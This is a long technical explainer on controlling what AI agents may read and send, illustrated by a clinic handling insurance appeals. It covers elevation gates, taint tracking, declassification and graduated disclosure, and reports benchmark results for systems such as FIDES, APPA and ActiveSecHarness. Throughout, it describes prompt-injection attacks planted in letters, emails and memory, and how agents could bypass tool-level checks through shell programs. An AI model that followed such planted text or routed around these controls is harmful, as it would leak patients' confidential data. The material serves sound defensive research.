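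At the clinic, a rule can refuse any request outside the user's clearance and approve routine elevations, such as ring 2 access to the bill of the patient in the current task. A second model can flag or refuse suspicious requests, but it shouldn't be able to approve a move to ring 1. The treating doctor can decide whether the agent may open clinical notes. Even if she set the task herself, her confirmation is useful after the agent has read outside text, because it shows that she wants the note opened.

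### How many approvals an agent needs

The number of interruptions depends partly on how the agent plans. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* defines autonomy as the fraction of consequential actions that an agent can carry out without human approval while remaining secure. It measures autonomy by approval load, the total number of human interventions across all successfully completed tasks, and by completion rate at *k*, the share of all tasks completed with at most *k* interventions each.

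Prudentia is an agent built on top of FIDES. FIDES enforces policies without giving them to its planning model, so the model may read untrusted text unnecessarily and then need approval for its next action. Prudentia's model receives the policies and tracks its own context's label. Before it reads hidden text, it must explain why it needs the text and list its expected next actions.

These are the results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs:

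| Agent | When it needs a person | Approval load | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | When an action breaks a policy | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | When an action breaks a policy | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | When an action breaks a policy, or to approve untrusted text | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

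Prudentia needed about one-seventh as many approvals as the ordinary agent. Allowing one approval per task raised its completion rate from 72.7 to 79.5 per cent, and allowing more barely raised it further. This suggests that one well-placed request can achieve most of what repeated requests do.

The advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia had an approval load of 23.8, compared with 7.8 for FIDES, and completed fewer tasks without approval. However, approval load excludes tasks that the agent failed, so FIDES's low load may partly reflect that it completed fewer tasks overall with GPT-4o.

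Prudentia also ran on WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. It needed no approvals there, and no attack succeeded with any of the four models tested. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6 to 61.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model and site. But the legitimate tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so they would not require an elevation, because the agent never had to read hidden text to decide what to do.

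Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because users can approve data instead of actions. If an email contains ten tasks, a user can approve the email as trustworthy once instead of approving ten actions. In the clinic, a staff member could approve the refusal letter in the same way, but if they missed the line in small white type, the agent would treat that line as trusted too.

The researchers deliberately left out a similar shortcut for confidential data. Whether it is right to release private information depends on the situation, so they had a person approve each action separately. The clinic should likewise not let one approval make a clinical note available for every later purpose.

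No people took part in the study. The researchers counted the actions that would need approval and assumed that a person would approve them whenever the agent completed the task. They didn't measure delays or mistaken approvals, and their tests focused on planted instructions, not on requests to read more sensitive data. Because of the extra planning, a task with GPT-4o cost roughly four to ten times as much with Prudentia as with the ordinary agent with policy checks, although the researchers hadn't tried to reduce the cost.

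### Credentials that expire with the task

To elevate an agent, the gate usually gives the harness a credential, such as a token that the records system accepts. If the token remains valid for a month, anyone who copies it can use it for that long, even if the elevation was meant to last five minutes.

In Silverlock's design, the system issues a credential for a specific agent, user and task, and the credential expires no later than the task does. It works only with a secret key that the harness holds and the model never receives, so a copied credential is useless by itself. The standard proof of holding this key covers the type of request and its web address but not the rest of its contents. The harness therefore has to finalize the whole request before the check and send it unchanged. Otherwise the agent could get approval for one patient's note and then change the patient number.

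The credential also sets a ceiling on what the task can ever do. An approved template lists the permissions for a type of task, and the system keeps only those that the user and the agent also hold. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares financial records every night. Its ten-minute ceiling covers one outside report, two ledgers, a support service and one channel for posting the result.

Silverlock doesn't let anyone raise that ceiling while the task is running. If the agent needs more authority, the system must authorize a new task in a fresh, isolated environment. This is stricter than Microsoft's elevation, which gives the same agent more privilege and keeps whatever is already in its context. The clinic can combine the two if its appeal template allows "one clinical note for the disputed visit, with the treating doctor's approval". Elevation then activates a permission the clinic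 has already considered. A request for another patient's note falls outside the ceiling and requires a new task.

Templates will sometimes be too narrow. Silverlock proposes reviewing past runs to find permissions that agents never use and refusals that repeatedly stop legitimate work. Repeated refusals are weak evidence by themselves, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked normal. A person therefore reviews each proposed change, and an approved change applies only to future tasks. Silverlock presents this as a reference architecture and gives no test results.

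### Stepwise permission in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its November 2025 revision added stepwise consent (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The current rules are in *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the 28 July 2026 revision. In November 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced a move to two releases a year. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and security for large organisations among the priorities for future releases, so the rules may change.

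MCP uses scopes, which are named permissions attached to a token. If the clinic's records system used MCP, a request for a clinical note would work like this:

1. The harness connects with a token for basic functions, such as `appointments:read`.
2. The agent requests the note. The records server refuses with the error `insufficient_scope` and names the scope it requires, such as `notes:read`.
3. The harness adds that scope to those it has already requested and asks the authorization server, which issues tokens, for a new one.
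4. The user gives consent if the authorization server requires it.
5. The harness retries the request with the new token, but only a few times.

This procedure adds permissions gradually but doesn't remove them. Because the harness combines old and new scopes, an agent that needed clinical notes at nine may still have access to them when it requests a bill at ten. The clinic can prevent this by issuing a separate short-lived token for each elevation. *MCP02:2025*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, similarly recommends time-limited permissions, repeated checks during long tasks and approval for temporary elevation.

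A valid scope also doesn't show that the user is still present. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database with permission the user granted three hours earlier. MCP's step-up procedure has no standard way to require a fresh confirmation. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that agents may keep working long after the user's first interaction, which makes old consent a greater problem for them than for ordinary software.

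The receptionist can't authorize the release of a clinical note, so the authorization server must check the effective clearance and send any required approval request to the doctor. Scope names need the same neutral wording as titles and refusals, because requiring `psychiatry:read` could reveal that a psychiatric file exists.

Developers can't assume that every MCP tool follows these rules. Authorization is optional, and local connections that use a program's standard input and output take their credentials from the surrounding system. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes using an official example client to test separate permissions for each tool, and concludes that step-up authorization isn't yet a solved problem. The clinic should test the whole sequence, including a refusal and an expired token, with its own software before relying on it.

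### The preferences of the person concerned

The clinic sets the clearance and task rules, but the person whose information is involved may want stricter limits. Kochar and colleagues sorted the privacy preferences that users of agents might express into five groups: whether an agent is present, what it collects, how others use or share that data, whether the agent stays after a task, and what it may do without asking. Two of the preferences apply directly to elevation. A user can forbid an agent to gain new access beyond its original task, and can decide which kinds of action the agent must ask about first.

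The researchers built eight prototypes. In one, a user lets a productivity assistant read files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds tools for sending email and tracking behaviour. Software compares each tool with a record of the tool types the user accepted and keeps the new ones off until the user approves them. In another, a travel agent must ask before taking any type of action the user hasn't set a preference for, such as sending passport details to an airline. If the user isn't available, the agent must postpone the decision or decline the action.

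These prototypes show that software can enforce such preferences, but the researchers don't report tests with real users. They also audited documentation for 30 AI products from 18 companies in October 2026. Only 40 per cent of the settings and actions they found had a documented default, so users often can't tell what a product permits by default.

In the clinic, the agent's user is a member of staff and the information belongs to a patient, so the user's preference isn't enough. The clinic could record that a patient doesn't want an AI agent to read psychiatric notes, and the gate could then refuse the elevation even when the doctor's clearance allows it. A patient's preference should only narrow access, so the receptionist would still lack clearance for the clinical note even if the patient agreed to broader use.

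Asking first by default is harder with patients, who are rarely present when an agent handles a bill. If the gate waited for a patient's answer every time, routine claims would stop. The clinic could apply its ordinary rules to bills unless the patient has objected, and ask about clinical notes in advance, either when the patient registers or before the clinic starts an appeal.

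## Limiting what an agent can send after it has read sensitive data

When an elevation expires and the agent returns to ring 3, it can no longer open more clinical notes, but the note it has read stays in its context and may survive in a summary of the conversation. The agent may also have saved a draft letter to a file or stored a fact about the patient in its long-term memory, and those copies remain too.

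The gate therefore has to record the context's taint as well as the ring number. The taint is a label based on what the agent has already read. It limits where the agent may send anything, while the ring limits what the agent may read next. An agent that is back in ring 3 can still have a Restricted taint.

### Taint tracking step by step

The gate tracks taint in four steps:

1. At the start of a task, the context has the label of the user's request, usually Routine with no compartments.
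2. When an item enters the context, the gate raises the context's label far enough to cover that item.
3. Anything the model writes gets the context's label, because software can't reliably tell which parts of the context influenced it.
4. Before anything leaves the agent, the gate compares its label with the label of the destination.

If the agent has read items with levels ℓ<sub>1</sub> to ℓ<sub>n</sub> and compartments C<sub>1</sub> to C<sub>n</sub>, the context's label is

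(max(ℓ<sub>1</sub>, …, ℓ<sub>n</sub>), C<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ C<sub>n</sub>)

The gate allows the egress only if the destination's label dominates this one, which is Bell-LaPadula's "no write down" rule.

Suppose the clinic has cleared its medical director for both billing and clinical data, and she asks the agent to write an appeal. For this claim, the insurer may receive Confidential data in the billing compartment. The taint then develops as follows:

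| Event | Label of the new item | Context's label afterwards | May the agent email the insurer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director asks for an appeal | Routine, no compartments | Routine, no compartments | Yes |
| The agent reads the bill | Confidential, billing | Confidential, billing | Yes |
| The agent enters ring 1 and reads the clinical note | Restricted, clinical | Restricted, billing and clinical | No |
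| The elevation expires | None | Restricted, billing and clinical | No |

When the agent tries to send the appeal, the gate blocks it both because Restricted is above the insurer's level and because the insurer's label doesn't include the clinical compartment. The gate doesn't search the letter for the diagnosis, so the agent can't get around the check by paraphrasing. For the same reason, the gate would also block a harmless email asking for the insurer's fax number.

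Some tools read and send data in a single call, so the timing of the check matters. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. A gate that checks only the context's label before the call would allow the email, because the label does not yet reflect the ledger. APPA, their system for enforcing such policies, works out what the label would be after the read and refuses the call before it runs. It also checks the data a tool returns before adding it to the context, in case the data is more sensitive than the tool's description indicates.

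### Reader lists and trust labels

A label can also list the people who may read an item. FIDES, the Microsoft research system that keeps untrusted text in variables, supports such labels. When an agent combines two items, only people on both lists may read the result.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in his inbox. One message, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who would like to know the figures but isn't authorized to see them yet. After reading both messages, the agent's context has the label

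{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, his name would be on both lists and the agent could send the reply. No attacker is involved here, so the check also protects against an agent that overshares by mistake.

FIDES labels record both trust and who may read the data, and Costa and colleagues describe a rule for each. The agent may take a consequential action only in a trusted context, and it may send a message only to people allowed to read everything that went into it. The second rule alone wouldn't stop planted text from steering the agent, but it would limit where the information could go.

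One of Microsoft's sample policies, for posting to a chat channel, is too loose for a clinic. It allows any message written in a trusted context. In an untrusted context, it asks a person unless every member of the channel may read the content. This prevents planted text from triggering a disclosure, but an agent that had read only the doctor's own note, which is trusted, could still post it to a channel that includes the insurer. The clinic should apply both of FIDES's rules to every outgoing message.

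For such labels to work across different products, the tools have to supply them. Microsoft puts them in the metadata of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). GitHub's tool server can already label files from private repositories as private and trusted, and files from public ones as public and untrusted. For tools that don't supply labels, Microsoft has released a gateway that adds them, but somebody has to write a labelling function for each tool and write or choose a policy for it. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has an experimental mode that updates the context's label after every tool result. So far, this mode covers only some of GitHub's tools and no other MCP servers. A clinic would probably have to write its own labelling functions for its billing and records software.

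Taint tracking follows data, so it can miss what an outsider infers from an agent's choices. Suppose the agent has a tool that orders the insurer's cancer-claims form and takes no input. If the agent uses it only for patients with cancer, the insurer learns the diagnosis even though the request contains no patient data. The clinic could prevent this by treating every outside request as egress, even an empty one. Costa and colleagues decided against a rule that strict because an agent that had read anything secret could then take almost no publicly visible action.

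### Label creep

Even the ordinary rules can stop an agent from doing unrelated work. After reading one clinical note, the director's agent can't email a different insurer about a different patient's bill, because the Restricted label applies to everything it writes. This is label creep, in which a sensitive item's label spreads to all later work the item might have influenced.

Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo, the benchmark of everyday tasks. These are the shares of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack:

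| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with taint checks | FIDES with taint checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Taint checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate by half or more in three of the four groups. FIDES recovered part of the loss because it puts a value in a variable whenever reading the value would raise the context's label. But the checks blocked little in travel tasks, because many of the tools those tasks use may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data reaches the wrong person. FIDES did worse on these tasks because GPT-4o had trouble working with variables.

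In the attack tests, 152 planted instructions succeeded against the ordinary agent when it ran without checks, and none succeeded when it ran with them. The researchers had marked as untrusted exactly the fields where the benchmark plants instructions, so the labels missed nothing. FIDES also hid values in this experiment only when they were untrusted, not when they were merely confidential. The table therefore mainly shows how reading untrusted text limits what an agent can do. A clinic's agent would run into label creep mostly after reading trusted but secret notes, and these tests provide little evidence of how much work that would block.

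Dividing the work among several agents reduces label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), without running any language models. They generated random tasks made of tool calls that depend on one another, marked some calls as sensitive, and counted how many calls introduced a sensitive label or ran with one. An agent that received labelled information kept the label for the rest of the task, and nothing could lower it.

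The sensitive label spread less when agents communicated directly than when they relied on intermediaries. With five working agents and four sensitive calls in a 20-call task, sending everything through a coordinator put about 5 percentage points more of the calls under a sensitive label. Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 20 reduced the share of calls affected, but if all the agents can contact one another, it also increased the number of links to monitor from 10 to 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few particular agents also reduced the spread.

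None of these arrangements eliminated label creep, because some later steps need the result of a sensitive step. The clinic could use one agent for clinical notes and another for appointments, but the appeal would still need information from the note. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone isn't enough and that agents also need a way to declassify information.

The clinic has three main remedies, which it can combine:

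| Remedy | What the main agent receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read the note in a child agent and discard it | Nothing, or a result that the gate has checked | The child's actions remain after the child is gone |
| Return only a declassified result | An answer or passage that a rule allows out | A careless rule or approval releases too much |
| Label each item separately | Only items that don't raise its taint | A label that is too low lets sensitive text through |

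### Reading the note in a child agent

A child agent can read the clinical note so that the main agent doesn't have to. In APPA, the child starts with a copy of the main agent's conversation and the same label, because that conversation includes whatever the main agent has read. If the child started with a clean label, an agent could leak a secret by creating a child to send it.

When the child opens the note, only the child's label rises. Its work can then end in one of three ways:

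- **The system discards the child.** The main agent's context and label stay as they were.
- **The child returns a labelled value**, such as a sentence from the note. If this would raise the main agent's label, the main agent must explicitly accept the restriction.
- **The child returns a checked value.** The value may be a cleaned-up version of the data or an answer in a form that the main agent fixed before the child read anything, such as yes or no, a number within a set range, or a choice from a closed list. These fixed forms exclude free text.

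The answer can still be false, as with an isolated second model. Restricting the answer to a fixed form also doesn't declassify it. A yes-or-no answer about a Restricted note stays Restricted unless the clinic's policy gives that particular answer a lower label.

If the clinic's main agent has already read the insurer's letter, a child that starts with a copy of that agent's conversation will also have any instruction planted in the letter when it opens the note. To avoid this, the clinic can create the child before the main agent reads the letter or use a fresh agent, as it can for an elevation.

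Discarding a child removes its transcript but doesn't undo its actions, such as sending a letter or changing an appointment. APPA therefore records completed actions in a log that all the agents in a task share, so a rule that allows only one appeal per claim still applies after the child is discarded.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 corporate workflows they wrote themselves. Across three models, APPA completed 88 to 90 per cent of runs, and no attack succeeded in any of the 600 runs. When the researchers removed child agents from the GPT-5.6 Luna version, completion fell from 88 to 56.5 per cent, and still no attack succeeded. This is fairly direct evidence that child agents recover work that taint tracking would otherwise block, at least in workflows designed to cause that problem.

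The comparison with FIDES in the same tests is less informative, because the difference in results reflects the policies as well as the systems. Two FIDES configurations completed 36 to 46 per cent of the runs, and attacks succeeded in 26 to 35 per cent. The APPA team set up both configurations with policies that left out rules the tasks depended on, such as limits on the exact recipient.

No attacks succeeded against APPA in 720 runs on AgentThreatBench either, a benchmark the team didn't create, and APPA completed between 64.2 and 76.7 per cent of tasks. It did poorly on tasks involving poisoned memory, completing 71 of 150 runs with ordinary prompts, while a FIDES configuration that didn't check what passed from memory to the user completed all 150. But when the prompts encouraged agents to follow embedded instructions, 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded against that FIDES configuration.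 The two benchmarks together contain only 44 task designs, which the team ran many times, so the lack of successful attacks on APPA is weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests.

### Rules for declassification

The appeal must contain something from the clinical note, so the clinic eventually has to release part of it. Reading more can't help a blocked agent, because each read either leaves the label unchanged or makes it more restrictive. When APPA blocks a call, it therefore gives the agent a list of permitted next steps, such as requesting approval, using an approved transformation or creating a child agent. Without these lists, completion on Bench-Corp with GPT-5.6 Luna fell to 35 per cent, a larger drop than removing child agents caused.

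APPA can release information in two ways. An approved transformation, such as a program that removes account numbers, produces a version of the data with a lower label. Alternatively, a person, a fixed rule or another model can approve one outgoing call, within limits the organization has set in advance. The approval applies only to that exact call and doesn't lower the context's label, so the next message needs its own approval.

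For appeals, the clinic could write a rule like this:

- **Source:** the clinical note for the disputed visit.
- **Content:** only sentences that the treating doctor has selected.
- **Recipient:** the insurer handling the claim, at the address in the clinic's own records.
- **Approval:** the medical director, who reads the complete letter.
- **Use:** one letter.

The gate shows the director the finished letter and address, marks the sentences that came from the note, and lists what the insurer would learn that it isn't otherwise allowed to know. Microsoft's sample policy includes a similar warning that lists the people who would gain access to a message. After the director approves the letter, the gate stores a hash of the letter and address and sends exactly that version. If the agent adds a paragraph after approval, the hash no longer matches and the gate requires a new approval.

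The doctor should choose the sentences because the agent has read the insurer's letter. A line planted in the letter might not be able to send the note anywhere, but it could lead the agent to suggest the most revealing passages as the strongest evidence. The director may approve them if she assumes the agent chose them for medical reasons. In security research, robust declassification means an attacker can't influence what a system releases. The clinic gets closer to this if a person selects the sentences from the original note.

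Removing hostile content from a document doesn't make it less secret. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes ActiveSecHarness, a security layer for coding agents. In this system, sanitizing a text, for example by removing hidden characters, improves its trust label but leaves its sensitivity unchanged. Only removing the secret or getting a waiver from a person can lower the sensitivity. If a clinic let sanitizing lower sensitivity too, a psychiatric letter could become Routine after a scan for planted text.

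### Labels on summaries, memories and files

Labelling items separately works best before the model reads them. FIDES can label each field of an email, so the agent can see a trusted date while the untrusted message stays in a variable. Once the model has read a clinical note, separate labels on the inputs no longer help, because the note could influence every sentence the model writes afterwards.

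Costa and colleagues describe a possible way around this, which Siddiqui and colleagues developed. Software estimates which messages in the context influenced a response, then has the model write the response again using only those messages. The clinic's agent could write its fax-number email this way, without the note in the context. The new email can't quote the note, so it can have a lower label. But the method requires extra model calls, and the context must not include anything the agent wrote after reading the note.

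If a harness summarizes a conversation that includes the note, the summary gets the note's label, even if it doesn't appear to mention the patient's illness. The clinic could have the harness write two summaries, one from the material that entered before the note and one from the whole conversation. When the agent returns to ring 3, the harness would start a new context from the less sensitive summary and keep the other for the next approved elevation. Deleting the note from the old context isn't enough, since the agent's later messages may repeat it.

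AgentKernel labels each long-term memory individually. The alternative is one label for a whole session, which Zou and colleagues describe as safe but unusable, because one untrusted web excerpt makes most of the session's memories inaccessible. Since an attacker may be able to distort the labels on individual memories, AgentKernel also has a separate check at the operating-system level that limits what the agent's tools can do, regardless of a memory's label.

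A clinic can't assume that its harness handles stored material safely. *HarnessSafe* (2026) tested seven widely used harnesses on 328 cases in which a risk persists in stored material. The harnesses varied considerably in how well they contained the risk, and changing either the harness or the model changed the result. The clinic should test its harness and model together, and again after replacing either one.

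Files create a similar problem when several agents share a folder. One agent might copy part of a clinical note into a draft, and another agent that has never opened the note might email the draft. ActiveSecHarness keeps a ledger of labels for the files in the folder. A file takes on the label of any agent that writes to it, and an agent takes on the label of any file it reads. The agent that opens the draft therefore becomes as restricted as the agent that wrote it.

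### Why a single taint flag isn't enough

The simplest taint is a yes-or-no flag, which doesn't distinguish between a secret and an untrusted document. ActiveSecHarness tracks trust and sensitivity separately. Its trust scale runs from trusted through sanitized and derived to untrusted, while its sensitivity scale has only public and sensitive. An agent that has read an outsider's public bug report can still edit files and run tests with the network turned off. Once it has read a secret, it can't use the network or run arbitrary commands, even if the source is trusted.

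Hegelich and colleagues compared three kinds of defence on 12 five-stage attack sequences and 12 legitimate programming workflows. An idealized policy that judged each action without remembering earlier ones missed 4 of the 12 attacks. Reading a file and contacting a website may each be acceptable, but together they can leak the file. A single yes-or-no flag rejected 10 of the 12 legitimate workflows. The two-part label, together with the ledger, stopped every attack and rejected no legitimate workflow.

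The researchers wrote these test cases themselves, and wrote only a few. Even if the 12 workflows were a random sample of ordinary work, zero rejections would be consistent with a true rejection rate of up to about 26 per cent. On a different set of 132 attack steps, which the researchers also wrote, ActiveSecHarness blocked 124 at first and all 132 after they added five rules. A perfect score on their own tests therefore partly reflects how long they have worked on the system.

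The legitimate workflows also started from reports in an issue tracker, which are untrusted but usually public. They show that an agent can keep working after it reads untrusted text, which is useful to a clinic that receives letters from insurers, but they provide much less evidence about how it can do so after reading a secret. With only two levels of sensitivity, a bill and a psychiatric note would both count as sensitive, and an agent that had read either couldn't email the insurer. The clinic would have to replace the two-level scale with its own three levels and compartments.

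More detailed labels can improve protection, but they can also cause more false alarms. *SafeFlow* (July 2026), a different system from the 2025 protocol of the same name, tested policies with between 4 and 14 labels. Attacks succeeded 22.1 per cent of the time with 4 labels and 8.9 per cent with 14, while false alarms rose from 5.4 to 7.4 per cent. The larger policies also had more rules, so the improvement doesn't come from the labels alone.

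### Covering every way out

Taint tracking protects only the routes that the gate checks. If the agent can run shell commands, it can start another program that sends data without going through the email tool. *ActPlane* (2026) raises this objection to FIDES and to CaMeL, the system that has the model write a program before it sees any data. Both apply their checks when the agent calls a tool, so they can't monitor what a program does after the call starts it. ActPlane instead tracks labels in the operating system, so the labels follow data from one program to another and persist when the harness starts a new context.

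In *Beyond Guardrails*, Silva, Carvalho and Feitosa tested whether removing an agent's tools also removes its access. They set up one local agent in three ways and planted an instruction to read a protected value and send it to a test server. The agent obtained the value in 6 of 10 runs with all its tools, and in 6 of 10 after the researchers removed selected tools. When they changed the permissions on the file holding the value so that the agent's account couldn't open it, the agent tried in 8 of 10 runs and never succeeded.

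None of these 30 runs delivered the value to the server. In a small set of repeat runs, the agent with all its tools delivered it once. The experiment used one small model, so the rates don't predict what another agent would do. But direct tests of the version with fewer tools showed that programs could still read the value and reach the server. The clinic should therefore use the operating system to block all network access from the agent's account except to the gate, and have the gate send approved emails itself.

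## Matching the detail of an answer to the reader's clearance

The controls described so far assume that a model may repeat anything it has read. Another approach is to give the model the whole record and train it to tell each reader only what that reader's role allows. Suppose the receptionist and the treating doctor both ask the clinic's agent why the insurer refused a claim. In both cases the agent has read the bill, the refusal letter and the clinical note, but its answers differ:

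| Reader | Answer |
|---|---|
| Receptionist | The insurer doesn't cover this treatment for the recorded diagnosis. Please ask the treating doctor to check the diagnosis code before we appeal. |
| Doctor | The policy covers this treatment only for severe depression, and your note of 3 March records a moderate episode. The note also says that two earlier medicines failed, which may support an appeal. |

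The receptionist gets a useful next step instead of a refusal, and the doctor gets the clinical detail.

*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents match the detail of their answers to the reader's clearance. In its example, a senior manager and a junior analyst both ask for a summary of a quarterly financial report. The manager receives specific figures and client information, while the analyst receives an overview that omits the sensitive figures, masks the clients' names and describes the company's strategy only in general terms. The system would take into account each person's role, the setting, the apparent purpose of the request and the relevant law. The work is a position paper without experiments. It recommends a separate reasoning engine for access decisions, because planted text that manipulated the main model could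 otherwise compromise the access control too.

In *Contextual Candour*, Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) trained models to adjust their answers, a method they call graduated disclosure, and measured the results. No separate engine decides how much to reveal, so the model that reads the restricted facts also makes that decision.

### Roles and layers

The model receives the reader's role, a complete record and a question. The surrounding system sets the role, which the researchers assume is correct. The model first writes its reasoning, which may mention restricted facts, and then a separately marked answer. Only the answer is meant for the reader, so a harness that displayed the reasoning or copied it to an open log would leak those facts.

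The researchers used two datasets. They invented the business records in GRADIENT, and adapted MediNote from an existing collection of clinical notes by adding made-up patient names. Each record has layers of increasing sensitivity, and each role can see everything a lower role can see:

| Dataset | Role | Layers | What the role adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADIENT | Intern | 1 | Public description |
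| GRADIENT | Business analyst | 1–3 | Summary and detailed figures |
| GRADIENT | Department manager | 1–6 | Operations, technology and strategy |
| GRADIENT | Executive | 1–8 | Confidential matters and board decisions |
| MediNote | Administrative staff | 1–2 | Identity and reason for the visit |
| MediNote | Clinical support staff | 1–4 | Medical history and symptoms |
| MediNote | Nurses and doctors | 1–6 | Test results and treatment |

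The model receives each record as continuous text with the layers mixed together, so it has to identify each fact's layer.

### Rewarding the right level of detail

Srivastav and colleagues trained their model with reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to each question, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Earlier work had used reinforcement learning to reduce inappropriate disclosure. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports a substantial reduction after training on about 700 synthetic examples. Graduated disclosure also rewards the model for giving each role a suitable amount of detail.

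A second model, GPT-4.1-Nano, acts as the judge. It estimates what share of an answer falls into each of three sensitivity bands. In MediNote, the bands are layers 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. The software divides each band's share equally among its layers, then adds up the share the reader may see, M<sub>auth</sub>, and the share the reader may not see, M<sub>unauth</sub>. The routing reward is

R<sub>route</sub> = 2.0 M<sub>auth</sub> − 1.2 M<sub>unauth</sub>

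Here are two possible answers to a member of the administrative staff, who may see only the first band:

| Answer | Share in each band | M<sub>auth</sub> | M<sub>unauth</sub> | Routing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly about the visit, with one detail of the medical history | 90%, 10%, 0% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.80 − 0.12 = 1.68 |
| Describes the visit, history and test results | 30%, 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.60 − 0.84 = −0.24 |

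The first answer scores close to the maximum of 2, even though the one detail might be a history of depression. The reward is even less precise for GRADIENT's interns, who may see layer 1 but not layer 2. Both layers are in the same band, so an answer entirely within that band scores 0.4 whichever layer it came from.

Other parts of the reward set targets for each role's answers, including their length and how many figures they should contain. An executive's answer, for example, loses points if it contains fewer than 12 figures. Without such targets, a model could avoid leaks by giving everyone the same vague answer. When the researchers removed the whole reward for level-appropriate detail, answers averaged between 51 and 62 words for every role, and the leak rate rose from 6.28 to 29.84 per cent.

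### Penalising leaked facts

A separate penalty covers individual facts. The judge receives a list of facts that the reader isn't cleared to know and checks whether the answer discloses any of them, including in paraphrase or as a rounded figure. Apart from a small surcharge for personal identifiers in GRADIENT, the penalty for each leaked fact is

P = −3.0 (0.85*c* + 0.15*m*)

where *c* is the judge's confidence, from 0 to 1, and *m* is 1.0 for an exact disclosure, 0.9 for a paraphrase and 0.6 for an approximation. The three worst leaks in an answer count in full, and any others count at 70 per cent.

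If the judge is 90 per cent confident that the first answer in the table discloses an exact fact, the penalty is −3.0 × (0.765 + 0.15) = −2.745. Adding the routing reward of 1.68 gives −1.065, so one leaked fact makes a positive score negative. The penalty for an approximate disclosure would be −2.565, which is almost as large, so the model gains little by rounding a secret figure. Without this penalty, the leak rate was 31.20 per cent.

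The lists of forbidden facts are needed only for training and testing. Once trained, the model receives just the role, the record and the question.

### Results

These are the results for Qwen-2.5-14B, the model on which the method worked best:

| Method | Leak rate, GRADIENT | Correct, GRADIENT | Leak rate, MediNote | Correct, MediNote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure policy in the prompt | 46.52% | 89.63% | 58.05% | 81.28% |
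| Allow-or-refuse gate | 61.04% | 95.24% | 54.02% | 79.08% |
| Training on full answers and refusals | 55.69% | 96.72% | 51.02% | 82.92% |
| Graduated disclosure | 6.28% | 96.39% | 9.74% | 94.55% |

The leak rate is the share of answers that disclose at least one forbidden fact. An answer is correct if it agrees with the record, even if it leaves out details, so graduated disclosure reduced leaks without making Qwen's answers less accurate. Two further training runs on GRADIENT gave leak rates of 4.55 and 7.31 per cent.

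The other models did worse after the same training. Llama-3.1-8B leaked in 14.76 per cent of GRADIENT answers and 38.36 per cent of MediNote answers, and Gemma-3-12B in 16.56 and 27.20 per cent. The newer GPT-5.1, with only a policy in its prompt, leaked in 17.92 and 26.96 per cent. A clinic therefore can't assume that training a small model will protect records better than prompting a stronger one.

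These averages also understate the risk from restricted readers, because they include roles that are allowed to see every layer and so can't receive a leak. Executives account for a quarter of the GRADIENT tests, and nurses and doctors for a third of the MediNote tests. Without these roles, Qwen's leak rate is about 8.4 per cent on GRADIENT and 14.6 per cent on MediNote.

One published example shows how a partial answer can reveal too much. Staff with different clearances ask a model whether a patient has any test results. The model tells administrative staff only that several tests took place, and gives medical staff the findings, including a brain tumour. It withholds the results from clinical support staff, who aren't cleared for them, but tells this group that one test was meant to investigate a possible brain tumour. Unless they already knew this from the medical history, they have learned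 the most sensitive part.

Limiting answers to 50 words reduced leaks. On GRADIENT, the trained Qwen model's leak rate fell to 2.42 per cent, and the rate for the untrained model with a policy prompt fell from 46.52 to 23.88 per cent. A clinic could adopt a word limit without training a model, though neither rate is low enough to protect a psychiatric history.

### Why the allow-or-refuse gate leaked

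The "gate" in this comparison is a classifier that reads the question and the reader's role, then decides whether the system should answer. If the classifier allows the question, an ordinary model answers from the complete record. Srivastav and colleagues adapted the gate from work by Almheiri and colleagues, which *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) criticises for using small, simplified datasets.

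On GRADIENT, the classifier learned to refuse questions that contained words such as "confidential", "board" or "salary" when the reader lacked access to the top layers. But an intern can ask for a project's key metrics without using any of those words, so the classifier allows the question and the model may include the development cost, which interns aren't cleared to see. The classifier setup leaked more on GRADIENT than the model with a policy prompt, probably because the model behind the classifier had no instructions about what to withhold.

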